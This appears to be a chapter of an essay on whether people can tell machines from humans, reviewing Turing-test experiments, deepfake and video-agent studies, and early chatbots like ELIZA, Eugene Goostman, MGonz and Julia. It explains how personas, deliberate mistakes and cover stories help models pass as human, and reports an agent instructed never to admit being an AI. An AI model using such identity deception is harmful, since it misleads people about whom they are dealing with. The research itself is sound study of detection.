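The 73 per cent figure comes from an experiment by Jones and Bergen, first released in 2025. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a platform that pays research participants. Each of the 284 participants played eight games, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator had five minutes to message two witnesses, one human and one machine, in side-by-side conversations, then chose which was human and gave a reason. The analysis covers 1,023 games, typically about eight messages long. Every machine waited before replying, longer when the messages were long, so that instant answers wouldn't give it away.

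The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot. The three language models played with a basic prompt, which contained instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with recent news and facts that real participants would know, such as the payment or the current psychology courses. In other games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMA had a persona prompt, which added the character of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang.

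| Witness | Undergraduates | Prolific participants | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA's low win rates show that the interrogators were trying. If they had been choosing at random, ELIZA would have won half its games too.

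The evidence is weaker for LLaMA than for GPT-4.5, whose win rate was clearly above 50 per cent in both groups. Among the undergraduates, LLaMA with a persona won 49 of 108 games. Allowing for sampling error, its true win rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 55 per cent, so the undergraduates may have had a modest ability to recognise it.

The undergraduates did better than the Prolific participants against every machine. Jones and Bergen suggest that sharing a campus with the human witnesses helped, because an interrogator could ask about the latest slang or where to get lunch. Most of the undergraduates still picked GPT-4.5 over a fellow student.

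A witness wins by matching what the interrogator expects of a person, or by not matching what they expect of a machine, and plenty of real people do neither very well. GPT-4.5's results therefore don't show that it is more human than people are. Jones and Bergen also point out that nobody asked the human witnesses to play an introverted 19-year-old. The witnesses might have won more often with that instruction.

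The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how. This is a small obstacle for an operator, who only has to find a good prompt once and can then reuse it in any number of conversations. But Jones and Bergen tried five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study and kept the combinations that did best. Their results therefore show what an operator can achieve with careful testing, and an operator who skipped it would probably do worse.

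### Mistakes that counted as human

Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of the games, such as asking what the witness had done that day. In half, they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences, and in 19 per cent they asked whether the witness was human. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent, although Turing had imagined questions about arithmetic and chess.

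Popular methods, such as asking about the weather or human experiences, were among the least effective, probably because the models had trained on a great deal of writing about these subjects. Interrogators were most often right when they said something strange, such as random keystrokes or made-up words, or when they tried a *jailbreak*, a message meant to override a model's instructions. So Lacker's old advice to include some nonsense may still have had some value. But few interrogators tried these methods, and those who did may have been better judges anyway, since Jones and Bergen didn't assign methods at random. The methods are also awkward to use outside a test, and Anna would have felt foolish typing gibberish to a friend who had just lost his brother.

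When interrogators explained their verdicts, they mostly mentioned the witness's writing style (27 per cent) or the flow of the conversation (23 per cent). Many wrote that they could just tell. Verdicts were right most often when they relied on how the witness handled questions or on something the witness didn't know. One interrogator chose a witness as the human for not knowing something any AI should know, and another did so because the witness had made an error.

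The hopeful argument treats a mistake as a sign of a machine, but these interrogators treated it as a sign of a person, and they were often right. Both can be correct, because people often make typos and have gaps in their general knowledge, but they rarely forget that their brother is dead. An observer therefore has to tell the two kinds of mistake apart. Anyone who assumes that machines don't make mistakes will take nearly every mistake a machine makes as evidence that it is a person.

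An operator can exploit that rule. According to UC San Diego, Bergen thinks the models won because they made mistakes as a human would, rather than because they showed knowledge. This is his interpretation, since the experiment didn't vary the number of mistakes separately from the rest of the persona. But his view fits Turing's reply to the arithmetic objection, in which the machine gets its sums wrong on purpose.

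ELIZA benefited from the same rule, though it wasn't designed to. Some interrogators who picked it as the human said that the witness was sarcastic, or that an AI wouldn't be so rude. They evidently expected a machine to be polite and helpful like modern chatbots, so ELIZA, a much cruder program, seemed human because it was neither.

### Three times as long

Five minutes, the length Turing suggested, is a short time in which to spot a machine. Jones and Bergen therefore ran a third study, in which 205 Prolific participants played 396 fifteen-minute games. Each conversation had about 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt.

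GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games, LLaMA 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.5 had, but the extra time may not be why, because the model had also changed. LLaMA is a fairer comparison because both studies used the same model and prompt with Prolific participants. Its win rate fell from 65 to 56 per cent, but with about 150 games in each study, a difference that large would occur about one time in nine even if time had no effect. Within the five-minute study, interrogators also did somewhat better against LLaMA in longer games. More time may therefore help a little, but after fifteen minutes interrogators still did no better than chance against GPT-5 or LLaMA.

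They gained less than the formula for Anna's chances suggests they should have. The formula treats every extra message as another chance to catch the machine, and leaves out the messages that reassure the reader. A witness who writes three times as much has more opportunities to contradict himself, but also more opportunities to seem human, for example by joking about his neighbours.

Fifteen minutes is still much shorter than seven weeks. Jones and Bergen suggest tests that last an hour or more, and judges who are experts in AI or psychology. They also suggest paying judges for correct answers or letting them practise with feedback. Any of these might improve detection, but their own experiments included none of them.

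### Traces that people missed

The machines did leave traces that computer programs could detect. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programs could pick the human witness in 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute games. The original interrogators were right in 55 per cent of these games. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of machine-written text, was right in 89 per cent. Two language models that simply read the transcripts, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, were right in 78 and 76 per cent.

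The persona prompt cut the human interrogators' accuracy from 69 to 40 per cent, Opus 4.6's from 96 to 59 per cent and GPT-5.5's from 93 to 58 per cent. GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed, but it was right only 59 per cent of the time when the machine was ELIZA, because it detects text that resembles the output of language models and ELIZA's text doesn't. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 recognised ELIZA every time.

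So a persona can hide a model's manner without removing its statistical patterns. But a human reader can't calculate how probable each word was, so those patterns only help someone in Anna's position if she has a reason to run the letters through a detector.

GPTZero's results also show how much a comparison can help. It was right 77 per cent of the time on single conversations and 89 per cent of the time on pairs, where the bell-curve model would predict about 86 per cent.

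These detection rates may be too optimistic for newer machines. The best judges were released after GPT-4.5 and LLaMA, and their developers may have trained them on text from those models. The interrogators were also trying to unmask the machine, so the transcripts probably contain more clues than an ordinary chat would.

### Voices

Speech gives a listener more clues. *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems that listen to speech and answer in speech, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. In a recording studio, 28 volunteers talked to the systems about everyday topics, often after asking them to play a friend, a mother or a taxi driver. The researchers also collected conversations between people, and made a third set by having text-to-speech programs read scripts aloud. In an online game, 397 players then listened to recordings, mostly 20 to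 60 seconds long, and said whether the second speaker was human.

None of the nine systems passed. Players took them for human in 7 to 31 per cent of trials, even though Li and colleagues had removed some of the most obvious clues. They had discarded recordings in which a system revealed what it was, and had evened out the pauses so that slow replies would not give it away. Players took real speakers for human in 87 per cent of trials in English and 70 per cent in Chinese, so in Chinese they mistook people for machines about three times in ten.

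The researchers had people rate the recordings on 18 qualities to find out how listeners could tell the systems from humans. The systems came close to human speakers in logical coherence and in remembering what the other speaker had said, but did much worse on rhythm, stress, hesitation, breathing and emotion. They also agreed too eagerly, as Mayor and colleagues had found with simulated telephone calls. In an example from Li and colleagues, someone mentions a five-day trip to Korea and the system calls it an absolutely amazing choice.

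Most of these tells are in the sound of the voice, so a listener can notice them in any sentence. The kind of mistake that exposed Anna's pilot, a contradiction, can take weeks to appear. Flaws in the voice are quicker to detect, but developers could remove most of this evidence at once by making a better voice.

### Does experience help?

In the speech test, players most familiar with AI were right 78.8 per cent of the time, compared with 64.2 per cent for the least familiar. Li and colleagues conclude that it may become harder for machines to pass as human as the public gets to know AI. That would support the last step of the hopeful argument, that people learn faster than the mistakes disappear.

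Familiar players may have gained some of their advantage just by being more suspicious. The test set contained 430 recordings, and in 288 of them the second speaker was an AI system or a synthetic voice. If the game played all the recordings equally often, someone who always answered "machine" would have been right 67 per cent of the time, which is better than the least familiar group managed. But familiar players beat that 67 per cent by almost 12 points, so they must have had some skill as well. Younger players also did better than older ones, and a comparison of different people at one time can't show that anyone improved with experience.

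In the typed games, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use predicted accuracy, in the five-minute studies or the fifteen-minute one. The number of games an interrogator had completed predicted accuracy among the Prolific participants in the five-minute study, but not among the undergraduates. Jones and Bergen checked many participant characteristics, so a link in only one group could easily be a coincidence. Their interrogators got no feedback after each round, while players in the speech test earned points for correct answers.

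Familiarity would plausibly help more with voices than with text. People who often talk to an AI system learn how it sounds, and in 2025 asking it to play a taxi driver didn't change that very much. But a persona prompt does replace the tidy, helpful style that people learn to recognize from often typing to ChatGPT.

### Four guests in a room

*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a group version of the Turing test with 17 people and 19 language-model agents. A program put them into chat rooms of four for three minutes, without revealing how many were human, and then asked everyone to name the humans. The agents ran on four fairly small models that anyone can download.

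Di Maio and colleagues report that the human judges were 72 per cent accurate, but they are inconsistent about what they counted. In their text, an answer is correct only if it names all the humans in the room and nobody else, so a guess has one chance in eight of being correct. They also report a *precision* of 50 per cent and a *recall* of 66 per cent. In the text, these seem to mean that half of the participants whom judges called human were human, and that judges found 66 per cent of the humans. In a graph caption, however, the machines are the participants to be found.

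The three figures are easier to reconcile if they all count participants individually, with humans as the ones to find. A precision of 50 per cent then means that judges called equal numbers of machines and people human. Their errors were those machines plus the people they missed, so the number of errors equals the total number of people. Since 28 per cent of the judgements were errors, 28 per cent of the participants judged must have been people. A judge who called everyone a machine would therefore also have scored 72 per cent.

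On this reading, the judges still had some skill. They called 66 per cent of the people human, but only about 25 per cent of the machines. They had fairly obvious clues. The people's messages averaged about five words, while the machines' were more than three times as long, and the people made about twice as many spelling mistakes.

Misspellings may again have helped a machine pass as human. Qwen2.5-14B misspelt words most often, at close to the human rate, and judges were least accurate against it, at 64 per cent. They were most accurate, at 74 per cent, against gpt-oss-20b, which misspelt least. With only four models this could be a coincidence, but it fits the typed games, where some interrogators trusted a witness because of a typo. Thirteen of the 17 people came from computing, so the study is weak evidence about the general public.

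### Why the results differ

People did much better in the speech test than in the typed games, and the possible explanations are the medium, the prompt and the models themselves. The length of the conversations can't explain the difference, because the speech recordings were the shortest of all. Having a real person for comparison can't explain it either, because that should have helped Jones and Bergen's interrogators in the typed games. The listeners were also at a disadvantage because they couldn't ask questions.

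Players recognised the text-to-speech recordings as artificial 64 per cent of the time, even though many of the scripts closely followed real conversations, so the words should have sounded fairly human. The voice alone evidently helped players a good deal. They recognised most of the nine conversational systems more easily still, probably because what those systems said, or how they responded to the other speaker, provided further clues.

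The best evidence on the prompt's effect comes from the typed games, because GPT-4.5 played them with and without a persona. The speech systems got at most a few sentences asking them to take a role and sound human. Di Maio and colleagues gave their agents personalities but ran them on much smaller models than GPT-4.5, which may be why the personalities helped less.

Older results fit this explanation. Jones and Bergen mention earlier three-party tests in which judges identified older language models more than 90 per cent of the time. In the 2023 online game *Human or Not?*, people chatted with a single partner for two minutes. Di Maio and colleagues report that players correctly guessed whether their partner was human 68 per cent of the time overall, but only 60 per cent when the partner was a bot. Those bots had backstories, used slang and made deliberate errors, and some left mid-game.

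The newest imitator in these experiments was GPT-5, from 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, both from 2026, only judged old transcripts, so these studies don't show how well they or any later model would pass as a person. GPT-4o with the basic prompt did no better than ELIZA, so a newer model isn't necessarily a better imitator. But a model that could work out for itself how to seem human wouldn't need an operator to write its persona, and it might not show the large gap seen between GPT-4.5's two win rates.

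## Do people notice when nobody has warned them?

The judges in these tests all knew they might be dealing with a machine, but Anna didn't. A warning would have made her read the pilot's letters more closely and made her readier to blame a machine for anything odd in them.

That readiness can matter more than the close reading. Suppose that a slip like the one about the brother turns up in 1 in 20 long correspondences with machines and in 1 in 2,000 with people. Spotting it should multiply Anna's odds that the pilot is a machine by 100. If she were judging a Turing test, she would start with even odds, and the slip would make her 99 per cent sure. But if she thinks that 1 in 1,000 correspondents on gardening forums is a machine, the same slip takes her only to about 9 per cent, so she would be right to consider grief or drink first.

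Tests in which people are warned therefore overstate how often people would recognise a machine in everyday life, even if the machine and its mistakes are the same.

### Honest by default

In his *truth-default theory*, the communication researcher Levine (2014) proposes that people don't start with more suspicion because they presume that what others tell them is basically honest until something triggers doubt. In his IAI essay *When to believe lies*, he writes that people don't consciously think about honesty or dishonesty without a motive or a trigger. He considers this sensible, since most people are honest most of the time and nobody could hold a conversation while checking every sentence.

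Triggers include an obvious motive to lie, a shifty manner, a statement that the listener knows to be false, and a tip from somebody else. The pilot gave Anna none of these for seven weeks. He never asked for money, and she had no quick way to check what he told her about the water company. The brother was the first trigger, and it mainly gave her a reason to wonder whether the pilot was telling the truth. The theory gives no reason to think that people easily go further and wonder whether they are talking to a human at all.

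This needn't conflict with Mercier's view that people are vigilant, because in truth-default theory a clash with what the listener already believes is one of the triggers for suspicion. Under both views, people may not question a friendly stranger with a plausible story.

*Lie–truth judgments* (Levine and Street, 2024) compares truth-default theory with a closer rival, the *adaptive lie detector account*. On this account, people make informed guesses, and when they have no good clue about a particular statement, they rely on how honest people usually are in that situation. Anna would then trust the pilot because most gardeners are honest, rather than because it never occurred to her that he might be lying. On either account, she is less likely to catch him without a warning.

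The theory was originally about people deceiving people. *Automated Trust* (Levine, 2026) applies it to AI, starting with students who used references that an AI had made up. These students presumably knew they were using a machine, so this is content deception without identity deception. They had no trigger for suspicion, so they didn't check the references.

### A fake among real clips

In an experiment from the early years of deepfakes, *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (2023), Lewis, Vu and colleagues showed about 1,080 people in the United Kingdom five clips of the actor Tom Cruise. Everyone first watched a minute of a genuine interview to learn how he looked and spoke. A third of them then saw only genuine clips. For the rest, the fourth clip was a deepfake by a visual effects artist, and the researchers warned half of these viewers that at least one clip was fake.

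Among the viewers who saw the deepfake without a warning, 32.9 per cent said afterwards that something had seemed out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1 per cent of those who saw only genuine clips. With about 360 people in each group, the experiment could have missed an effect of around five percentage points, but probably not a large one. The oddities viewers noticed had little to do with the deepfake. In both groups, the clip that people most often found odd was the second, which was genuine.

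Of the viewers who were warned, 21.6 per cent identified only the deepfake as fake, while 45 per cent said more than one clip was fake. The 21.6 per cent figure understates how well viewers judged individual clips, because a single mistake about any of the five counted as failure. Someone who judged each clip correctly 74 per cent of the time would get all five right about 22 per cent of the time.

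*Do content warnings help people spot a deepfake?*, an earlier version of the work, reported a detection rate of 10.7 per cent without a warning, half the rate with one. The published article omits this comparison. The comparison is rough because viewers without a warning said what had seemed out of the ordinary, while viewers with a warning said which clips they thought were fake.

People who had heard of deepfakes before were about 12 points more likely to report something odd, and younger people also reported more. Neither group was measurably better at spotting an actual deepfake, so they seem to have been more suspicious but not more skilled. Among viewers who were warned, confidence and earlier knowledge of deepfakes made no difference to success, though older viewers did slightly better, by about three points per decade of age.

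The experiment used one deepfake, by a skilled artist, of one very famous man. The following year, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues reported five experiments in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, in which 2,215 people judged real and invented political speeches. People did better when they could see and hear the speaker than when they had only a transcript, which is equivalent to what Anna had. This was true whether or not the experiment prompted them to think about fakes.

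### Two hundred video calls

The strongest evidence that people notice machines without a warning comes from video calls, where, unlike viewers of a clip, they can see how the other party reacts. For *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) recruited 200 people through Prolific for a study of video calls and told them that a "study representative" would guide them through a simple task. The representative was an AI agent made up of a language model, a synthetic voice and an animated face. Its instructions were to behave like a human and never mention being an AI. Depending on the task, it chatted with the participant, interviewed them for a teaching job, helped them plan a birthday party, or took turns with them to tell a story.

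After at least ten minutes of this, the participants reported how long they had taken to realise that they were talking to an AI. Most (80.5 per cent) said less than 10 seconds, and another 13 per cent said between 10 and 30 seconds. Six people said more than five minutes, and only two, or 1 per cent, said that they had never realised.

Participants also described what had given the agent away, and Barrington and colleagues sorted their answers with the help of a language model. The most common reasons were unnatural movement (18 per cent), the tone and pattern of the voice (16 per cent), facial expressions (11 per cent) and an appearance that was too perfect (11 per cent). Somewhat fewer people mentioned that the agent's mouth didn't match its words.

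The agents had other faults that seem much worse. They took 3.79 seconds to reply on average, and almost 37 in one case, whereas people talking face to face take about a quarter of a second. In two calls the agent abruptly changed language, once to Spanish and once to German. The agents also could not hang up, so they said goodbye repeatedly, and one told the participant to stay on the line and made up a code for claiming the payment. The agents spoke 46 per cent more words than the people did in roughly the same speaking time.

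Yet fewer than 7 per cent of the answers mentioned delays. That makes sense if most people really had decided within ten seconds. The agent spoke first, and its greeting could easily last that long, so people would have watched the face and heard the voice before they had to wait for a reply. What the agents said seems to have mattered even less, since participants rated the conversation "very realistic" more often than they did the looks or the voice.

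So these people, like the listeners in Li and colleagues' speech test, reacted to flaws that were constantly present. This is encouraging for video calls, but it is very little evidence about written messages, for which a seven-day scam study and a covert experiment on Reddit are better guides.

### Remembering the answer

The video study also has a serious weakness. Before asking any questions, the researchers told the participants that they had been talking to an AI. People who learn how something turned out tend to remember having expected it, which psychologists call *hindsight bias*. People may also be reluctant to admit that a computer fooled them. A participant who had only found the representative a bit stiff could sincerely remember, a few minutes later, having realised it was an AI.

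Some of the answers suggest that these memories were unreliable. One participant, who claimed to have needed more than five minutes, wrote that the strange movements of the mouth and face gave the agent away "from the very beginning". This person may have seen the distortions at once but taken five minutes to work out what they meant, or may have thought little of them until the researchers explained them. Participants most often rated the agents' looks, voice and conversation "quite realistic". That is slightly surprising from people who remembered seeing through them in ten seconds, although they may have meant realistic for a machine.

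The researchers also excluded 63 of 263 valid recordings, mainly for privacy and safety reasons, which could have affected the result. People who believed they were talking to a person may have been more likely to give away personal details, and so to be excluded. But even if the agent had fooled everyone in the excluded calls, 61 per cent of all participants would still have reported realising within ten seconds that they weren't talking to a person.

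It's hard to say how much hindsight added. A better study would ask people to describe the representative before telling them anything, and count how many mentioned AI unprompted. Researchers could also search the recordings, which Barrington and colleagues have made available, for the moment when people start to behave differently, such as when they ask whether they are talking to a robot. For now, it seems likely that most people recognise agents like these during a call, since so many could name specific and real faults, but the ten-second figure deserves much less trust.

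One of the two people who never realised they were speaking to an AI wrote that some glitches early in the call had probably distracted them from this. Glitches are common on video calls, and most people blame the connection. This participant noticed the glitches but apparently attributed them to an ordinary cause.

### Reading on autopilot

In text, people may not even notice the mistakes. In February 2019, OpenAI published writing samples from GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. In one, a scientist names a herd of unicorns after their distinctive horn, but in the next sentence they have four horns each. In another, the morning mist clears from a battlefield and the day turns to dusk. In a third, a resurrected President Kennedy explains in a speech that scientists have rebuilt his brain, partly using a sample from his chest.

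A writer who went through these samples at the time found that all of them looked normal when skimmed but absurd when read carefully. Whether the writer noticed the problems depended largely on interest in the subject. A passage about Spanish history, which interested the writer, was obviously nonsense, but one about video games, which didn't, seemed fine. Several of the writer's acquaintances couldn't find anything wrong with the samples even when asked to look for flaws.

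Nobody measured any of this, and one reader of the essay pointed out that the result would depend a lot on who was asked. But other readers recognised the experience. One compared it to reading past a repeated "the". People unconsciously correct small errors in a text, and they may correct its meaning too, by settling on the nearest thing that makes sense. Another had noticed the contradictions and attributed them to a sloppy writer. A third was reminded of clickbait, and remarked that nobody expects a political acceptance speech to make much sense.

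If this is right, a reader can fail to recognize an inhuman mistake in two ways, by mentally correcting it without noticing or by noticing it and blaming a careless human. Anna was unusually likely to avoid the first, because she liked the pilot and read his letters attentively. Few people read product reviews or comments on news stories that closely. Today's language models also make far fewer mistakes like the four-horned unicorn. Careless reading therefore matters more, because a reader who misses one mistake may not see another for a long time.

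### The boy from Odessa

Someone who notices a mistake still has to decide what caused it. The best-documented example is Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that predates large language models, whose developers presented it as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa in Ukraine. One of them, Vladimir Veselov, explained in the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) that the boy could claim to know anything, but his age made it perfectly reasonable that he didn't know everything. Being Ukrainian could also excuse mistakes in his English.

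In June 2014 Goostman took part in a series of Turing tests at the Royal Society in London. Thirty judges each had five minutes to question it and a real person side by side, and could call either of them human or machine, or say they were unsure. The university announced that Goostman had convinced 33 per cent of the judges that it was human, and had therefore passed the Turing test. *Can machines think?* (Warwick and Shah, 2015) reproduces the ten conversations behind that figure. Only six of those ten judges had called Goostman human, which is 20 per cent of the thirty, and the other four were unsure.

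Goostman's mistakes were obvious. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published his chat with an online version of it in *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that's All Over the News*. When he asked which was bigger, a shoebox or Mount Everest, Goostman replied that it couldn't make a choice right now. It said a camel had between two and four legs, "maybe, three", and a little later gave the same answer, word for word, for an ant.

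*No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) argued that anyone with the slightest familiarity with chatbots could have unmasked Goostman quickly, and that the judges evidently lacked it. That can't be the whole explanation, because according to Warwick and Shah, one of the six judges who called it human was an expert on machines and robotics who knew well how machines converse. Like the participants in the video study, Goostman's critics also had the advantage of knowing the answer before they looked at the evidence. One of Aaronson's readers wondered how many real people the critics would have called machines by the same standards. Three of the ten judges mistook the person they were questioning alongside Goostman for a machine.

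According to the score sheets, four of the six judges who called Goostman human decided that he wasn't a native speaker of English. At least two of those four had heard nothing about Ukraine, and had apparently inferred that he was foreign from sentences like "Where do you came from, by the way?" The judges agreed on little else. One thought that Goostman was a teenage girl, and another that he was a grown man and a native speaker.

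Warwick and Shah note that Goostman didn't reveal the basis of its character in most of these conversations, so the judges mostly didn't know the cover story its developers had carefully prepared. It only had to make the kind of mistake that some person might make, because the judges then imagined a suitable person themselves.

Eugene also made his failures look like personality. If he couldn't answer a question, he asked one back, changed the subject or made a joke. When a judge asked whether his guinea pig was male or female, he told her to ask the guinea pig. When another judge asked about breakfast, he called the question provocative and refused to answer, and she told him he was a bit rude. She later marked him as human and marked the real person, whose answers were polite and rather dull, as a machine. Warwick, quoted in Coventry University's *Turing test transcripts reveal how chatbot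 Eugene duped the judges* (2015), credits Eugene's success to light-hearted, idiosyncratic replies and humanlike errors.

Most strangely, four judges called both of their partners human, even though the organisers had told every judge beforehand that one partner would be a person and the other a machine, and had checked that they understood. These four had a much stronger warning than anyone gets in ordinary life, yet they still believed the explanations they had found for Goostman's behaviour. The other twenty judges identified Goostman correctly, and five minutes is not much time to talk to two partners at once. But Anna, with no warning, would have had far less reason to look beyond the first explanation that came to mind.

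A good cover story describes a person who is more likely to make the machine's mistakes. Suppose the pilot had mentioned in his first week that he had been getting muddled since a fall. Slips like the one about his brother might then appear in 1 in 40 correspondences with men like him, instead of 1 in 2,000. If machines still make them in 1 in 20, spotting one only doubles Anna's odds that he is a machine, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 500. A judge who began at 50 per cent would still reach only 67 per cent. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones, but they illustrate how much an operator can gain by mentioning a fall.

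Most oddities in a conversation have an ordinary human explanation. A bad connection can explain a long pause, a child may not know things that any adult would, and almost anything can be a joke. These explanations are hard to resist because they are usually correct, and a person who always rejected them would mistake many foreigners, children and people who were joking for machines.

Still, an innocent explanation can be tested, because if it is true, other things should be true too. Aaronson objected that he had known how many legs a camel has when he was 13. One of his readers used Google Translate to ask Goostman in Ukrainian where he lived, and Goostman, supposedly a boy from Odessa, didn't understand. A current language model would have answered in fluent Ukrainian, so that test no longer works. Anna could have asked the pilot for the notice of his brother's funeral, but it would be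 insensitive to ask that of a man in mourning.

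## How long did simple chatbots fool people?

The chatbot Eugene Goostman talked with each judge for five minutes. Cruder programs have kept people talking for an hour and a half, for thirteen days and, by one man's account, for nearly four months. Their mistakes look obvious on the page, and the people they deceived usually noticed something odd, but mostly didn't conclude that they were talking to a program.

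### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described the chatbot ELIZA in 1966. The program searched each sentence for keywords. If someone typed "I am worried about my sister", ELIZA could take the words after "I am", change "my" to "your", and put the result into a ready-made reply such as "How long have you been worried about your sister?" If it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase like "Please go on" or returned to an earlier remark. It had no information about sisters or worry. It might answer "I am in the shed and it's on fire" with "How long have you been in the shed and it's on fire?"

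ELIZA's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who avoids giving advice and repeats patients' remarks back to them. This role suited the program's method because such a therapist can answer a question with a question and doesn't need to know anything about what the patient is discussing.

Most people who used ELIZA knew it was a program. Some confided in it anyway, and Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room while she typed. People now call this the *ELIZA effect*, the tendency to credit a program with understanding or feeling that it doesn't have. The secretary knew she was typing to a program, so this wasn't identity deception.

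Popular accounts often blur this difference. The Independent's *A-Z of the digital world*, for instance, states that people who didn't know ELIZA was a program believed it was a person. Recorded cases are scarce, though Weizenbaum did write in 1966 that some people had been very hard to convince that ELIZA wasn't human.

The best-known case concerns a version of ELIZA at Bolt Beranek and Newman, a technology company in Cambridge, Massachusetts. According to *A Turing Test Passed*, a typescript of a story told by the company's Daniel Bobrow, a vice president came in one Saturday morning hoping to use the computer for a demonstration. He found a note on the teletype with instructions to type all messages there and end them with a full stop. He thought the replies came from Bobrow and grew annoyed at having his questions turned back on him. Then he forgot a full stop, so the program kept waiting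 for more input and didn't answer. He telephoned Bobrow, woke him, and asked why Bobrow was being so snotty.

A colleague told this as a funny story, so some of the details may have been embellished. The deception lasted only a few exchanges, but the vice president never realized from the replies that he was talking to a program. He noticed that they were odd and thought Bobrow was being rude, until Bobrow told him the truth.

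### An hour and a half of insults

In *How my program passed the Turing Test*, Humphrys (2008) describes writing his own version of ELIZA as a student in Dublin and replacing the therapist's sympathy with abuse. The program, later called MGonz, had no memory and responded only to the latest message. In February 1989 he connected it to BITNET, a university network, to answer messages that arrived while he was logged out. People who wrote to him had no reason to expect a program.

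On 2 May 1989 someone at Drake University in Iowa talked to the chatbot MGonz. The log that Humphrys put online runs from 20:12 to 21:39 and contains about 160 replies from MGonz, most of which arrived within seconds. One insult appears verbatim about 20 times.

The user noticed the repetition early. After 13 minutes he asked whether two people were using the account, and a few minutes later whether the "silly sayings" were on some sort of control. At 20:31 he complained that the other party sounded like a robot that repeats everything. He stayed for another 68 minutes, boasting about his sex life and defending himself when MGonz replied that it didn't believe him. In his last message he was still asking whether Humphrys stored phrases because he typed slowly.

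He had therefore worked out that the replies were ready-made, but assumed that a person was choosing them. This was a reasonable guess in 1989, when few people had come across a program that answered personal messages. Humphrys thinks that anger and embarrassment also kept the man from thinking clearly. The man may have half known that it was a program and been amusing himself, since he wrote at one point that it was "just becoming fun". But he spent over an hour defending his virility, which would be odd if he believed he was talking to a program.

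Luck also helped MGonz fool the man. When he asked for something new, the word "new" matched a list of holiday words, and MGonz replied that Paris is a beautiful city. He remarked that it had finally said something different. The code also contained several replies identifying the program as a computer, but none came up.

The conversation ended when the man stopped typing, not because of any particular mistake. Humphrys never identified him, so nobody knows what the man concluded afterwards.

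### Thirteen days with Julia

In the early 1990s, many people played *MUDs*, text-based virtual worlds where players type commands to move between rooms and talk to the other players there. Michael Mauldin of Carnegie Mellon University wrote Julia, a program that joined these worlds as a human player would. *What's An Agent, Anyway?* (Foner, 1993) describes how Julia mapped the rooms, gave directions, carried messages between players, and passed on gossip by repeating things it had recorded other players saying.

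Mauldin kept a log of one player's attempts to seduce Julia from 9 to 22 July 1992, and changed the player's name to Barry. Foner reproduces the log in *A sociological look at muds, Julia, and those who interact with her*, part of the same study. Mauldin cut about half of the log, mainly the more indecent proposals and Julia's refusals.

Julia's speed bothered Barry most. He asked at least four times how it could answer so fast. Once, Julia replied that it had PMS, and he promised not to bother it while it had "this chemical imbalance". When he asked where it was in real life, Julia gave the name of its virtual room, which came from the title of a robot user's guide. A day later Julia asked whether it had convinced him yet that it was a computer, and Barry said he guessed it was real. Later in that conversation he gave up and called it fake.

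The next day Barry finally asked other players whether Julia was real, and complained that she said the same things every time. One of them told him twice that it was "macros", or stored commands. Barry could still have believed that Julia was a woman who had saved her favourite phrases, which was much the same theory that the man at Drake had come up with himself. Mauldin thought Barry still hadn't understood. The log ends there, so the courtship lasted thirteen days, but Barry clearly wasn't certain throughout that Julia was real.

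Another player, Lara, was better at recognizing that Julia was a chatbot. She had met Julia a few times and found her a bore who talked only about ice hockey, yet didn't know what the Stanley Cup was. Lara wondered whether Julia had a disability such as Down's syndrome, tried to be patient, and then avoided her. Foner interviewed Lara without revealing that Julia was a chatbot, but his questions evidently made her curious. She went back and talked to Julia for about half an hour, and realized within five or ten minutes that it was a chatbot because it kept repeating its questions. She then checked with someone who knew.

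Lara had seen the same fault before the interview, when Julia asked her a second time whether she was a hockey fan. This time, she had a reason to look for an explanation. She also knew such programs existed, because she had once written sample dialogue for a friend's chatbot.

The players around Julia had learnt more about spotting robots than Barry had. When a newcomer called Robyn spent two or three hours with Julia, about half of the players she met warned her that Julia was artificial, which she already knew. Experienced players also checked the list of who was online, which was sorted by how long each had been connected. Robots automatically reconnected after a crash, so they usually came back first and sat at the bottom of the list, which players called the "'bot spot". This method could produce false alarms, because one of Foner's friends once appeared there after writing a small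 program to reconnect him.

This is perhaps the best early example of people adapting as the hopeful argument predicts. They could easily warn each other because the community was small, everyone met the same robot, and they could talk about it in the same room.

### Letters from Ivana

Robert Epstein was in a much better position than Barry to recognise a chatbot. He is a psychologist who had directed the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test contest, in the early 1990s, and he was editing a book on the subject when a chatbot fooled him. In *From Russia, with Love*, Epstein (2007) explains that he met "Ivana" on a dating site. She had an attractive photograph, wrote affectionate letters in poor English, and soon admitted that she lived in Russia, not in California as her profile claimed.

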